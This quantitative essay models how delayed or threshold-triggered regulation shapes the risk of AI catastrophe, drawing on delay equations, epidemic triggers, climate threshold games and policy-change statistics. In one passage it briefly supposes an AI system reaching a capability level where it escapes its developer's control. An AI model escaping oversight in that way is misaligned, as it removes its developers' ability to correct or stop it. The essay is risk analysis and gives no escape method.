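Suppose a society tolerates a certain level of danger, and let $y$ be the amount by which the actual danger exceeds it. Regulators reduce the danger in proportion to the excess they see, which is $\tau$ months old:

$$y'(t) = -k\,y(t-\tau).$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the response per month. If $y$ falls below zero, the rules are stricter than society wants, and regulators loosen them.

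*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) explains that how the excess then behaves depends only on the product $k\tau$. If $k\tau$ is no more than about 0.37, the excess shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots zero and swings around it, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

Wang (2014) derives both boundaries with elementary mathematics in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*. Substituting $y = e^{\lambda t}$ gives $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda\tau}$. For a smooth return, $\lambda$ must be a negative real number, say $-x/\tau$, and the equation becomes $k\tau = xe^{-x}$. The right-hand side never exceeds $1/e$, or about 0.37, so a smooth return is impossible when $k\tau$ is larger than that. For swings of constant size, $\lambda$ must be an imaginary number $i\omega$. This requires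 $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$, so $k\tau$ is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. One full swing then takes four times the lag, a result that also appears in *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026).

The next table uses a strength of 0.2 a month and assumes that the excess had been constant, at 1, before the response began.

| Lag | $k\tau$ | What happens to the excess danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
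| 1 month | 0.2 | Falls smoothly, halving about every 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 1.2 | Reaches zero at month 5, falls to −0.7 at month 11, returns to 0.46 at month 24 |
| 12 months | 2.4 | Reaches zero at month 5, falls to −1.9 at month 17, returns to 3.3 at month 39 |

With either of the longer lags, regulators reach their goal in month 5 but keep tightening for exactly the length of the lag, because the danger level they see is out of date. They then loosen for too long for the same reason.

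Strengthening a late response can therefore make it less stable. With a six-month lag, raising $k$ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises $k\tau$ from 1.2 to 1.8, and the swings grow instead of shrinking. With a 12-month lag, avoiding any overshoot requires $k$ below about 0.03. At that limit, the excess shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 12 months, and no other strength shrinks it faster in the long run.

The swings can't grow forever, since a response has a maximum strength. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves that they level off when an institution's response follows an S-shaped curve. In Itkin's simulation, 240 agents gain from breaking norms but face punishment based on old observations. With the lag fixed at 15 time steps, making the curve much steeper raised the share of runs with large swings from 16 to 64 percent. A step response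 is the steepest possible curve, so by Itkin's formula even a very short lag makes the response swing, provided it switches off as readily as it switches on.

Whether a lag caused large swings also depended on how the agents behaved. Agents that took immediate advantage of quiet periods were completely stable without a lag, but had large swings in 96 percent of runs once the lag reached eight steps. Agents whose behaviour never changed had no large swings. If AI companies push ahead whenever enforcement is weak, they are probably closer to the agents that took advantage of quiet periods.

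### A system-dynamics model of AI regulation

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, June 2026) describes a larger model built at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In the model's main balancing loop, capability causes harm, harm causes public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that limits capability. Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with an interest in AI obstruct it. Several reinforcing loops work against regulation. For example, AI improves itself, and economic dependence on AI generates funding for lobbying against a pause.

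The most informative part is a small sub-model with a growing capacity and a limiter. The gap between the two turns into new limits at some rate. If that rate is lower than capacity's rate of acceleration, capacity keeps growing exponentially. If the rates are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if the limits form faster, it levels off. The other inputs change only how soon this happens and at what level.

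A pair of equations reproduces this behaviour. Let $G$ be the gap, and suppose that capacity grows at rate $aG$ and the limits at rate $cG$. Then $G' = (a-c)G$, and the gap closes only if $c$ is greater than $a$. A lag in the limits changes the equation to

$$G'(t) = a\,G(t) - c\,G(t-\tau),$$

and $c$ can now be too large as well as too small. Suppose an unchecked gap doubles every six months, so that $a$ is about 0.116 a month. With a three-month lag, the gap settles at zero if $c$ is between 0.116 and 0.45. With a six-month lag, the upper limit falls to 0.19. Once $a\tau$ reaches 1, no value of $c$ works. That happens at a lag of 8.7 months, or 1.44 doublings, and legislation often takes longer.

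This limit applies to regulators who react only to what they last measured. Engineers compensate for a known lag by acting on a prediction of the present state. Regulators could likewise write rules for the models they expect to exist when the rules take effect, but they would then depend on their forecast of AI progress.

WillPetillo and colleagues recommend shortening the lags between an incident and the government's reaction, for instance through transparency laws. They think strengthening the reaction at each step is even more important, because signals weaken on the way from harm to regulation. The delay equation supports the first recommendation more clearly than the second, since a stronger reaction with the same lag can produce larger swings.

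A common objection to system dynamics is that it puts precise numbers on vague concepts and makes them look better understood than they are. This model rates capability from 0 to 1, where 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and also assigns a number to public grievance. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that assumptions they had never examined became obvious once they had to calculate with them, and that they ended up with more known unknowns than before.

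That justifies building such a model more than it justifies trusting its output. The team revised the model's logic whenever a result seemed implausible, so the results aren't independent evidence for what the team already believed. They also left sensitivity analysis for future work, so nobody knows which results would change with different inputs. The sub-model is more reliable, because its outcome depends on a ratio of two rates in which the units of capacity cancel out.

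There are few other models of this kind for AI. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in government AI systems and controversies about them. In the model, whether a scandal fades or grows depends on how strongly trust and controversy affect each other, how much one controversy leads to the next and how long people remember, but not on the scandal's size. The model doesn't include catastrophe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on climate change and public health for principles about when to regulate AI. Environmental and epidemic modellers have tested late responses in much more detail.

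### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used World3, the best-known system-dynamics model, to study how population and industry might outgrow the planet's resources. The model links population, industrial output, food, public services, non-renewable resources and pollution (Earth4All, *The Limits to Growth model*, 2022). In World3, growth continues past a sustainable level because its effects take years to appear, and then output and population collapse.

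Heinberg (2022), in *MuseLetter #348*, lists the book's twelve runs, two of which directly test the effect of delay. One stabilises population and industrial capital with policies that start in 1975, and the other postpones those policies until 2000. With the delay, the policies no longer produce a sustainable world, and shortages of food and resources appear before 2100. Stopping only population growth in 1975 isn't enough either, because industry keeps growing until it depletes its resources. An AI counterpart to this partial policy might be a cap on computing power that doesn't restrict progress in algorithms.

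Economists have attacked the book ever since, often because they think it underestimates how much prices and new technology respond to scarcity. That is largely a disagreement about the response function. If rising prices make firms save a resource long before it runs out, the lag is short and the overshoot small. The encyclopedia article *The Limits to Growth* also describes a criticism of the method. Forrester's first models were of companies, where managers could stop departments from making decisions that each made sense alone but together caused cycles. World3 has no such manager. This criticism resembles Shulman's objection to the growth models, though those models do assume a planner.

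The researcher Graham Turner has defended the book and argued that many of its critics misunderstood the model. The article reports that the model's output fits almost all the historical data within their uncertainty. But that fit is weak evidence for the collapse. In Resilience's *Facing the Limits to Growth*, one of the book's authors looked back after three decades and still put the end of growth up to 20 years ahead. Data from before growth ends mainly test whether the model gets growth right, and a model with much faster responses could fit them equally well.

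### Restrictions that switch on and off

Epidemics provide a better test because the lags are weeks instead of decades. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated an explicit step response for Great Britain in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Imperial College's Report 9, which informed British policy in March 2020. Social distancing, and in some versions school and university closure, began when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care exceeded a trigger. The restrictions ended when the number fell to a quarter of the trigger, and resumed if it exceeded the trigger again. Home isolation and household quarantine stayed in force throughout.

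The table gives their results over two years, assuming that each infected person would infect 2.4 others without any measures. With no response, 510,000 people die.

| Trigger (new intensive-care cases a week) | Deaths with closures | Time restricted | Deaths without closures | Time restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 8,700 | 78% | 85,000 | 87% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 77% | 87,000 | 83% |
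| 200 | 24,000 | 74% | 90,000 | 77% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 71% | 98,000 | 68% |

With closures, raising the trigger from 60 to 400 multiplies deaths by 4.5 and only slightly reduces the time people spend under restrictions. Without closures, the same change adds only 15 percent to deaths, because the weaker response fails almost regardless of when it starts. A forecaster who studied only the weaker response would therefore conclude that triggers hardly matter. The level at which restrictions end matters less than the level at which they begin. With closures and a trigger of 400, ending restrictions at three quarters of the trigger instead of one quarter raises deaths from 39,000 to 51,000.

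Triggers have to be this low because measures take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. Infections arriving from abroad double every five days early in the simulation, and at that rate cases would grow by a factor of 7 to 18 in that time.

The team later published code that reproduces these tables, so the arithmetic is easy to check. How people would behave is a bigger source of uncertainty. Ferguson and colleagues expected people to take precautions without a government order, but their simulation doesn't include this.

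Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled those precautions. As in Rahmandad and colleagues' model, the precautions rise and fall with the death rate. Here they multiply transmission by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+(\delta/\delta_c)^n},$$

where $\delta$ is the death rate, $\delta_c$ is the rate at which people halve transmission, and $n$ is the sharpness of their reaction. Deaths rise and then stay near $\delta_c(R_0-1)^{1/n}$, where $R_0$ is the number of people each case would infect without precautions. With $R_0=3$, $n=2$ and $\delta_c$ at 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million, deaths settle at about 71 a day while most people are still susceptible. Lengthening the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days adds a lag, and deaths swing increasingly widely around that level.

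A response to current harm may keep the harm at a level people tolerate instead of ending it. A constant hazard from AI would keep adding to the cumulative hazard, as it does under Gan's risk ceiling.

Real behaviour didn't fit this model well. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with mobile-phone data on movement in 17 US states and found that in most of them people started moving around more before deaths peaked. The team had to add fatigue to the model to reproduce this. None of the usual response shapes allows the response to weaken while the danger is rising.

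### An irreversible catastrophe ends the run

An irreversible AI catastrophe, unlike an epidemic wave, leaves no chance to respond better next time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly argues that controlling frontier AI requires information to arrive while intervention can still change the outcome. The first peak in danger therefore matters much more than whether later swings grow or shrink.

This can reverse the advice from the delay equation. If the gap again doubles every six months and the response first acts after 12 months, every response strength is unstable and so fails the usual test. But if $c$ is twice $a$, the gap first peaks at 5.4 times its starting size, in month 21. If $c$ is four times $a$, it first peaks at 4 times its starting size, in month 12, as soon as the response arrives. The stronger response is better if the first peak might be fatal, even though it leads to larger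 swings later. Strengthening the response further doesn't lower the first peak; only a shorter lag can. With a six-month lag, a strong enough response keeps the first peak to twice the starting size.

Too much caution after the first peak would cause losses, but society could recover from them. The danger returns only if regulators then loosen the rules too far. A ratchet, which allows rules to be tightened but not loosened, would prevent this.

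The more dangerous the first swing is, the more safely a forecaster can ignore later ones. If the first peak carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a second peak with the same cumulative hazard adds 19 points, raising the total to 94 percent. If the first carries a 10 percent chance, the second adds 9 points, almost as much as the first. A forecaster who expects moderate danger therefore still has to consider whether the response will last.

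## When the trigger sits close to the danger level

The hazard curves so far have mostly changed gradually. Suppose instead that nearly all the danger comes at one level of capability, such as the point where an AI system can first escape its developer's control. If AI reaches that level before a response is in force, the catastrophe happens with probability $P_0$. A fully effective response removes the whole risk if it starts a day before AI reaches that level, but none of it if it starts a day after. With $P_0$ at 50 percent, forecasters who disagree by two days about when a law takes effect could give estimates of 0 and 50 percent.

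In practice, nobody knows the danger level that precisely. Let the date at which AI reaches it follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the *spread*. A step response with trigger date $c$ and lag $\tau$ comes too late if the danger date falls before $c+\tau$, so the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = P_0\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+\tau-\mu}{s}\right),$$

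where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table gives this probability in percent, with $P_0$ at 50 percent.

| Response takes effect | Exact date known | Spread of 3 months | Spread of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months before the expected danger date | 0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| 3 months before | 0 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| On the expected date | 0 or 50 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 months after | 50 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
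| 12 months after | 50 | 50.0 | 42.1 |

The estimate rises with each month of delay at a rate given by the slope of this formula, which is $P_0/s$ times the height of the bell curve. The curve is highest at its centre, at $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ or about 0.4, so the estimate never rises faster than about $0.4\,P_0/s$ per month. With $P_0$ at 50 percent, a one-month delay adds up to 6.6 percentage points if the spread is 3 months, and up to 1.7 if it is 12.

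If moving the trigger by a month changes an estimate enormously, the forecaster is therefore assuming that the danger level is known very precisely. They should have to defend the spread they assumed for the danger level as well as their choice of trigger.

Errors in measuring capability widen the spread, because the response depends on measured capability while the danger depends on actual capability. If the measurement error is independent of the error already in the spread, the squares of their standard deviations add. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for METR's time horizons corresponds to about 7 months when capability doubles every six months. If that is one standard deviation, a spread of 3 months becomes 7.8 months, and a spread of 12 months becomes 14.

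The wider spreads are probably more realistic. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum danger threshold for cyberattacks but find important uncertainties in its numerical value, and they have even less data for biological weapons. Those thresholds are for harm by people who misuse AI, and the level at which AI could escape human control is surely harder to locate.

### How early the response has to come

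If $P_0$ is 50 percent, $\Phi$ has to be 0.1 to hold the risk to 5 percent, so the response must take effect 1.28 times the spread before the expected danger date. That is 3.8 months for a spread of 3 months and 15.4 months for a spread of 12 months. The trigger must come earlier still to allow for any lag. With a 12-month lag, it has to come 15.8 months before the expected date for the shorter spread and 27.4 months before it for the longer one.

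The margin also depends on the initial risk. If that risk is 75 percent, the margin grows to 1.5 spreads. If it is 10 percent, no margin is necessary, because a response on the expected date already halves the risk to 5 percent. These figures assume that the response always works. If it works only nine times in ten, its failures leave 5 of the original 50 percentage points of risk however early it starts, so no margin is large enough.

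*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests defining the margin by capability, for example by setting the threshold halfway to human expert level. But the right margin depends on the spread, so a fixed one will be too small for some dangers and larger than necessary for others. The paper also recommends more testing when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. Testing narrows the spread but takes time. By the formula, a month of testing is worthwhile only if it narrows the spread by at least 0.78 months (1 divided by 1.28), unless the developer stops advancing in the meantime.

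Kolt and colleagues would rather have regulators act on interim test results. They argue that the harm from delay can multiply as it spreads, while the burden of extra safeguards usually just adds up.

### If danger grows smoothly

The estimate can be just as sensitive to the date of the response even if there is no sharp danger level for the trigger to sit close to. There may be none, because AI improves in many small steps and danger probably grows smoothly as well. Whatever the shape of the hazard curve, if the response is fully effective from a given date, the remaining probability of catastrophe is the probability that it happens before that date. Delaying the response by a month therefore adds the probability that the catastrophe happens in that month.

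In the small model, where the hazard doubles every six months, the possible dates of catastrophe have a spread of about 8 months. In Gan's much steeper full-speed scenario, a three-month delay raised the risk from 36 to 75 percent, or 13 points a month. That is as fast as risk would rise at a sharp danger level whose date the forecaster knew to within 2.3 months. So smooth growth in the hazard makes timing less critical only if the growth is also slow.

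Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Kolt and colleagues point out that a model's overall training error falls predictably with scale, while its specific abilities can jump. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where earlier models had solved 2 percent. A jump in mathematical ability isn't necessarily a jump in danger, but it makes it harder to assume that danger will grow without jumps.

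In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a steady rate. There is no hazard while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. The hazard may jump when that firm crosses it, and can then grow with the distance above it.

A jump in hazard is milder than the edge in the normal-threshold formula, because crossing the threshold only starts the danger. If the hazard jumps to 0.1 a month and stays there, the chance of catastrophe in the first month above the threshold is 9.5 percent. However, a pause doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a firm three months of full-speed progress above the threshold has to pause for six months. At 0.1 a month, the chance of catastrophe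 during that pause is 45 percent.

In this model, firms can hold back out of self-interest if the danger past the edge is high enough, but they race if it is low. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because one firm can build a lead before the other notices.

### Threshold crossings as tail events

In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes a shortcut for estimating extreme harm. Perrier assumes that a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training, varies at random. Below a critical value the loss is zero, and above it the AI system jumps to a new state with a large loss. Perrier's theorem is that, for very large $y$, the chance of a loss greater than $y$ is effectively the same as the chance of crossing the critical value. Regulators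 could then limit extreme harm by keeping the parameter well away from that value.

The theorem can't be right for finite losses. As $y$ grows, the chance of a loss greater than $y$ must fall towards zero, but the chance of crossing the threshold stays the same. Perrier's main example also conflicts with the theorem. The theorem assumes that a tiny overshoot is enough to cause the largest losses, but in the example the loss grows with distance past the threshold, so the largest losses need the largest overshoot. The chance of crossing is then only an upper limit on the chance of extreme loss.

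If every crossing led to the same outcome, such as extinction, the two probabilities would be equal, but only by definition. The paper has no AI data and does not specify what the control parameter would be. The random variation it assumes also describes AI capability poorly, because capability mostly rises. Without a response, capability will probably cross any danger level within reach eventually, and the estimate depends on whether a response comes first. The advice to stay well away from the critical value is sound, but the normal-threshold formula already gives that advice and also shows how large the margin should be.

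### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Economists' games about climate change give some evidence on whether people would leave such a margin. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups cooperated to avert a disaster when they knew the threshold for it, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

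A follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to undermine collective action. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. The players announced non-binding proposals and pledges, then chose once how many chips to buy. The experiment had five versions with ten groups each, 500 students in all. The expected threshold was 150 chips in every version.

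| Threshold | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

(The first and last rows reuse the groups from 2012.)

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three wider versions, only one group had any chance, at 7 percent.

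Theory predicted a sharp change between the second and third rows. Within the uncertain range, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return and lowers the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. Buying it therefore benefits the player only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In every version, the group as a whole would have been better off buying enough chips to be safe.

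Other experiments find a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) had 300 students play in groups of six over ten rounds, with up to €40 each to contribute. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. When it could be anywhere from €0 to €240, only 2 of 10 groups contributed €120 in each of the two versions of the game where players knew the probabilities, and only 1 of 20 did where they didn't. A slow start lowered later contributions. The group that gave least contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while one that began with €14 reached €118.

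Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 people at an Australian university and added a warning halfway through. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 percent with a known threshold and 42 percent with an uncertain one. A warning that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132 raised the 42 percent to 61 percent, though with ten groups per version the improvement could be random variation. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, didn't help.

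The groups that received the precise warning gave $124 on average, close to the expected threshold. Only two of the ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe. In the normal-threshold formula, aiming at the expected threshold leaves no margin, so half of $P_0$ remains.

*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict these results, but it tested a different kind of uncertainty. In the study, 256 Colombian fishers shared a simulated fish stock, and cooperation did not break down when the stock was at risk of collapse. The fishers knew the stock level below which fish would recover more slowly, and were uncertain only about whether that change had happened. They could also talk to each other throughout. The study is therefore better evidence that people can cope with not knowing whether a danger is present than that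 they can cope with not knowing the danger level.

### From students to governments

These games are good evidence about the direction of the effect. The groups faced the same expected threshold and differed only in how much they knew about it, so the uncertainty must have reduced cooperation. Most of the players were students, but that may matter less than it seems. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that political elites reacted significantly differently from ordinary citizens in only 19 of the 162 comparisons in Kertzer's review of parallel experiments.

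The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to AI. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold before people act. But the dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the €15 loss. With a €150 loss it would be 158 chips, and even the 100-to-200 version would fall on the cooperative side. An AI catastrophe would be a far greater loss, so governments that believed in the danger might act despite much more uncertainty about where it lies. Governments that doubted the danger would behave as if the loss were small. The players had no such doubts because the experimenters told them that the threshold existed and what crossing it would cost.

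Governments also have options that the players lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions, as a way to enforce cooperation when fear of a threshold isn't enough. Slowing frontier AI might also depend on two governments rather than on ten equal contributors, as in the games. But the players gained no advantage over rivals by approaching the threshold, whereas AI companies and countries may expect to.

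The main implication for a forecaster is that the trigger depends on the spread. A wider spread calls for an earlier response, but the games suggest that it produces a weaker or later one. Widening the spread from 3 to 12 months raises the estimate from 7.9 to 20.1 percent if the response stays 3 months before the expected date. If the extra uncertainty also delays the response by 6 months, the estimate rises to 29.9 percent.

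## What statistics of past policy say about the shape of government responses

Unlike the players in those games, governments rarely know how uncertain the threshold is. But political scientists have used decades of budgets, laws and votes to work out how policy usually changes. Two well-known accounts seem to disagree. In *punctuated equilibrium*, policy barely moves for years and then changes suddenly, much like a step response. In the *thermostatic model*, the public wants less new policy the more it already has, and governments adjust gradually.

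### Why policy might jump

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1993. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) added a model of the decisions behind it. Politicians receive far more information than they can use, so they watch a few indicators and neglect the rest until something forces them to look. For instance, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse became public. Institutions add obstacles, because a new law needs agreement from many people who can block it. Jones and Baumgartner call the combined effect *friction*.

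In the simulation, the government receives a signal in each period. If the signal plus any backlog exceeds a threshold, the government responds to all of it. Below the threshold, it responds to only a fraction, and the rest joins the backlog. A signal in the opposite direction shrinks the backlog, so some problems subside without a full response.

Suppose the threshold is 3 and a signal of 1 arrives every month. If the government ignores everything below the threshold, it does nothing for three months and then responds with 4 in the fourth. If it responds to 40 percent of each weak signal, it responds with 0.4 a month for four months and then 3.4 in the fifth.

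The jump only brings the government's total response up to the total signal so far, though it looks like an overreaction because it is about four times that month's signal. Overshooting would take some extra push, such as politicians joining a bandwagon once action looks inevitable. Whether a government catches up or overshoots matters a great deal for AI risk.

### The evidence from kurtosis

The older theory, *incrementalism*, held that governments make small adjustments to last year's policy. If those adjustments reflect many independent problems, none of them dominant, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution. Friction should produce more tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal distribution has.

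The usual test is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the amount above 3 is *excess kurtosis*. If half of 100 government programmes grow by 10 percent and half shrink by 10 percent, the standard deviation is 10 points and the kurtosis is 1. If 98 stay the same, one grows by 71 percent and one shrinks by 71 percent, the standard deviation is still 10 points but the kurtosis is 50.

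Jones and Baumgartner first showed that attention alone can raise kurtosis. They summed five non-normal variables to imitate a government that watches five indicators. The total had a kurtosis of 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights, and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each. In their friction simulation, a threshold of three standard deviations with a 40 percent response to signals below it gave a kurtosis of 371, compared with 3 without friction.

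*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) measured 32 series of yearly or election-to-election changes in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. The next table shows some of them. L-kurtosis is related to kurtosis but depends less on a few extreme values.

| Series | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | 3 | 0.12 |
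| US presidential elections | 8 | 0.25 |
| Topics of *New York Times* stories | 27 | 0.28 |
| Topics of bills in the US House | 13 | 0.21 |
| Topics of US laws | 21 | 0.25 |
| US budget authority, by programme | 66 | 0.48 |
| Danish bills and government reports | 14 | 0.26 |
| Danish government spending | 87 | 0.43 |
| Belgian laws | 16 | 0.29 |
| Belgian budgets | 58 | 0.64 |

Kurtosis was above 3 in all 32 series and was highest for budgets in each country. Results were similar across the three countries, even though the US Constitution gives more people the power to block a decision than the Danish system does. This is good evidence that jumps are normal in democratic government and not specific to the United States.

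The evidence that lawmaking itself adds friction is weaker. US laws are no jumpier than presidential elections by L-kurtosis, and they are less jumpy than the news by both L-kurtosis and ordinary kurtosis. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from the media before any legislature gets involved. Ordinary kurtosis is also unreliable when the tails are this fat. One of Jones and Baumgartner's simulated values is 9,999.96 from 10,000 random draws, which is about the maximum possible for that many draws, so a single draw must have produced nearly all of it.

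Baumgartner and colleagues also plotted the budget changes on logarithmic scales and took the straight lines as a sign of a *power law*, in which even enormous changes stay fairly likely. Fatke (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warns that a straight line on such a plot is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. The excess of large changes is real whether or not they follow a power law, but a forecaster shouldn't extend the line to estimate the probability of a change larger than any on record.

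These results are harder to apply to AI because the normal benchmark assumes many unrelated problems, and Baumgartner and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for a single policy area. Extreme weather can make farm policy jump, and war can do the same to defence policy. They cite a study of French budgets since 1820 in which the jumps were nearly as strong with war and occupation left out, but that study covered all spending rather than one policy area. A sudden AI law might therefore be a proportionate response to a jump in AI capability or incidents.

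Kurtosis also ignores the order of events, so rearranging a budget's yearly changes leaves it the same. It therefore can't show how long a government waited before it acted, or whether it then caught up or overshot. The series on laws measures changes in each topic's share of laws, not how strict the laws are.

### A step with an uncertain date

Friction makes the policy response function a step, and nobody can say in advance what will trigger it. Baumgartner and colleagues say the threshold depends on context. A government can deal with only so many issues at once, so it may act on a problem in a quiet year and ignore a worse version during a war. A change of government matters less than one might expect. In a British study that Baumgartner and colleagues cite, only 6 of the 27 largest shifts in the government's stated priorities came in a new government's first year.

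Uncertainty about the date of the response raises the estimate of risk even if the average date stays the same. In the small model, a step response at month 18 gives a 12.9 percent probability of catastrophe. If the step is equally likely to come at month 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30, the average probability is 16.2 percent, because a late step raises the probability more than an equally early one lowers it. Adding a sixth equally likely possibility, that no step comes within the 36 months, raises the average to 21.8 percent.

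The kurtosis figures give a very rough idea of how long the wait for a large policy change might be. If a policy each year either stayed the same or jumped by a fixed amount in either direction, its kurtosis would be 1 divided by the yearly chance of a jump. A kurtosis of 66 would then mean that each programme jumps once every 66 years on average, and the figure of 21 for laws would mean one jump per topic every 21 years. If jump sizes instead followed a bell curve, jumps could be three times as common for the same kurtosis. A topic as prominent as AI should come up sooner than average, but forecasters who expect a major law within a year or two are assuming that AI is a considerable exception.

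### The public as a thermostat

The thermostatic model starts from voters instead of legislatures. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, defined the public's demand for more policy, here written $N$, as the level it wants, $W$, minus the level in force, $L$. From one year to the next,

$$\Delta N = \Delta W - \Delta L.$$

If the level of policy rises and people's wishes stay the same, their demand for more falls by the same amount. If policy exceeds what they want, demand becomes negative and they ask for less.

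Wlezien tested this on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. Surveys asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. Net support is the percentage who said too little minus the percentage who said too much. For defence, the estimated equation was

$$\Delta N_t = 11.53 + 0.66\,\Delta U_t + 0.60\,\Delta U_{t-1} - 2.70\,a_t,$$

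where $U$ is the percentage of people who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, and $a$ is the percentage change in the defence budget after inflation. Each extra 1 percent that Congress approved lowered net support for more spending by 2.7 points.

The constant means that demand for more defence spending rose each year even when nothing else changed. Congress had to raise the defence budget by about 4.3 percent a year (11.53 divided by 2.70) to keep demand where it was. Fifteen years is a small sample for an equation with four estimated numbers, but the main result is fairly stable. Without 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, the coefficient on the budget was still −2.46.

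Elsewhere the thermostat was weak or absent:

- For five social programmes, support responded to total social spending with a coefficient of only −0.18.
- When Wlezien looked at each programme's own budget, only welfare had a clear effect, at −0.14. Cities, education, the environment and health had none that he could distinguish from zero.
- For crime, foreign aid and space exploration, he found little or no reliable response.

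His explanation is that people can react only to policies they hear about. The news covered defence budgets but mostly not the budgets of individual social programmes. In the Niskanen Center interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka add that television and newspapers signal well where national policy is heading, and that the whole public adjusts to this signal, including people who follow politics less closely.

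Studies have found the same pattern in Canada and Britain, but evidence from other countries is thin. Soroka and Wlezien wrote in *Degrees of Democracy* (2009) that they knew of only three countries, these two and the United States, with long, comparable records of what people wanted governments to spend across many areas. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat describes opinion on partisan issues, while opinion on nonpartisan issues follows a different model and changes in cultural values produce long trends. AI regulation had supporters and opponents in both American parties in 2026, so it isn't clear that the thermostat applies to it.

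These regressions measure how the public reacts to policy, but the model also depends on governments reacting to the public. If what people want stays fixed and governments change policy in proportion to demand some months earlier, demand can overshoot and swing, just as the excess danger can under a late correction. American opinion did swing in Wlezien's data, towards conservative positions through the 1970s and liberal ones through the 1980s. He takes this as a sign that policymakers only partly followed opinion, since demand would otherwise have settled quickly.

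Even without a lag, a government that adjusts gradually falls behind if the level of policy people want grows exponentially. If that level grows at rate $a$ and the government closes the gap at rate $k$, policy settles at a share $k/(k+a)$ of what people want. If the level doubles every six months and the government closes a tenth of the gap each month, the share settles at 46 percent.

### When a law satisfies the public

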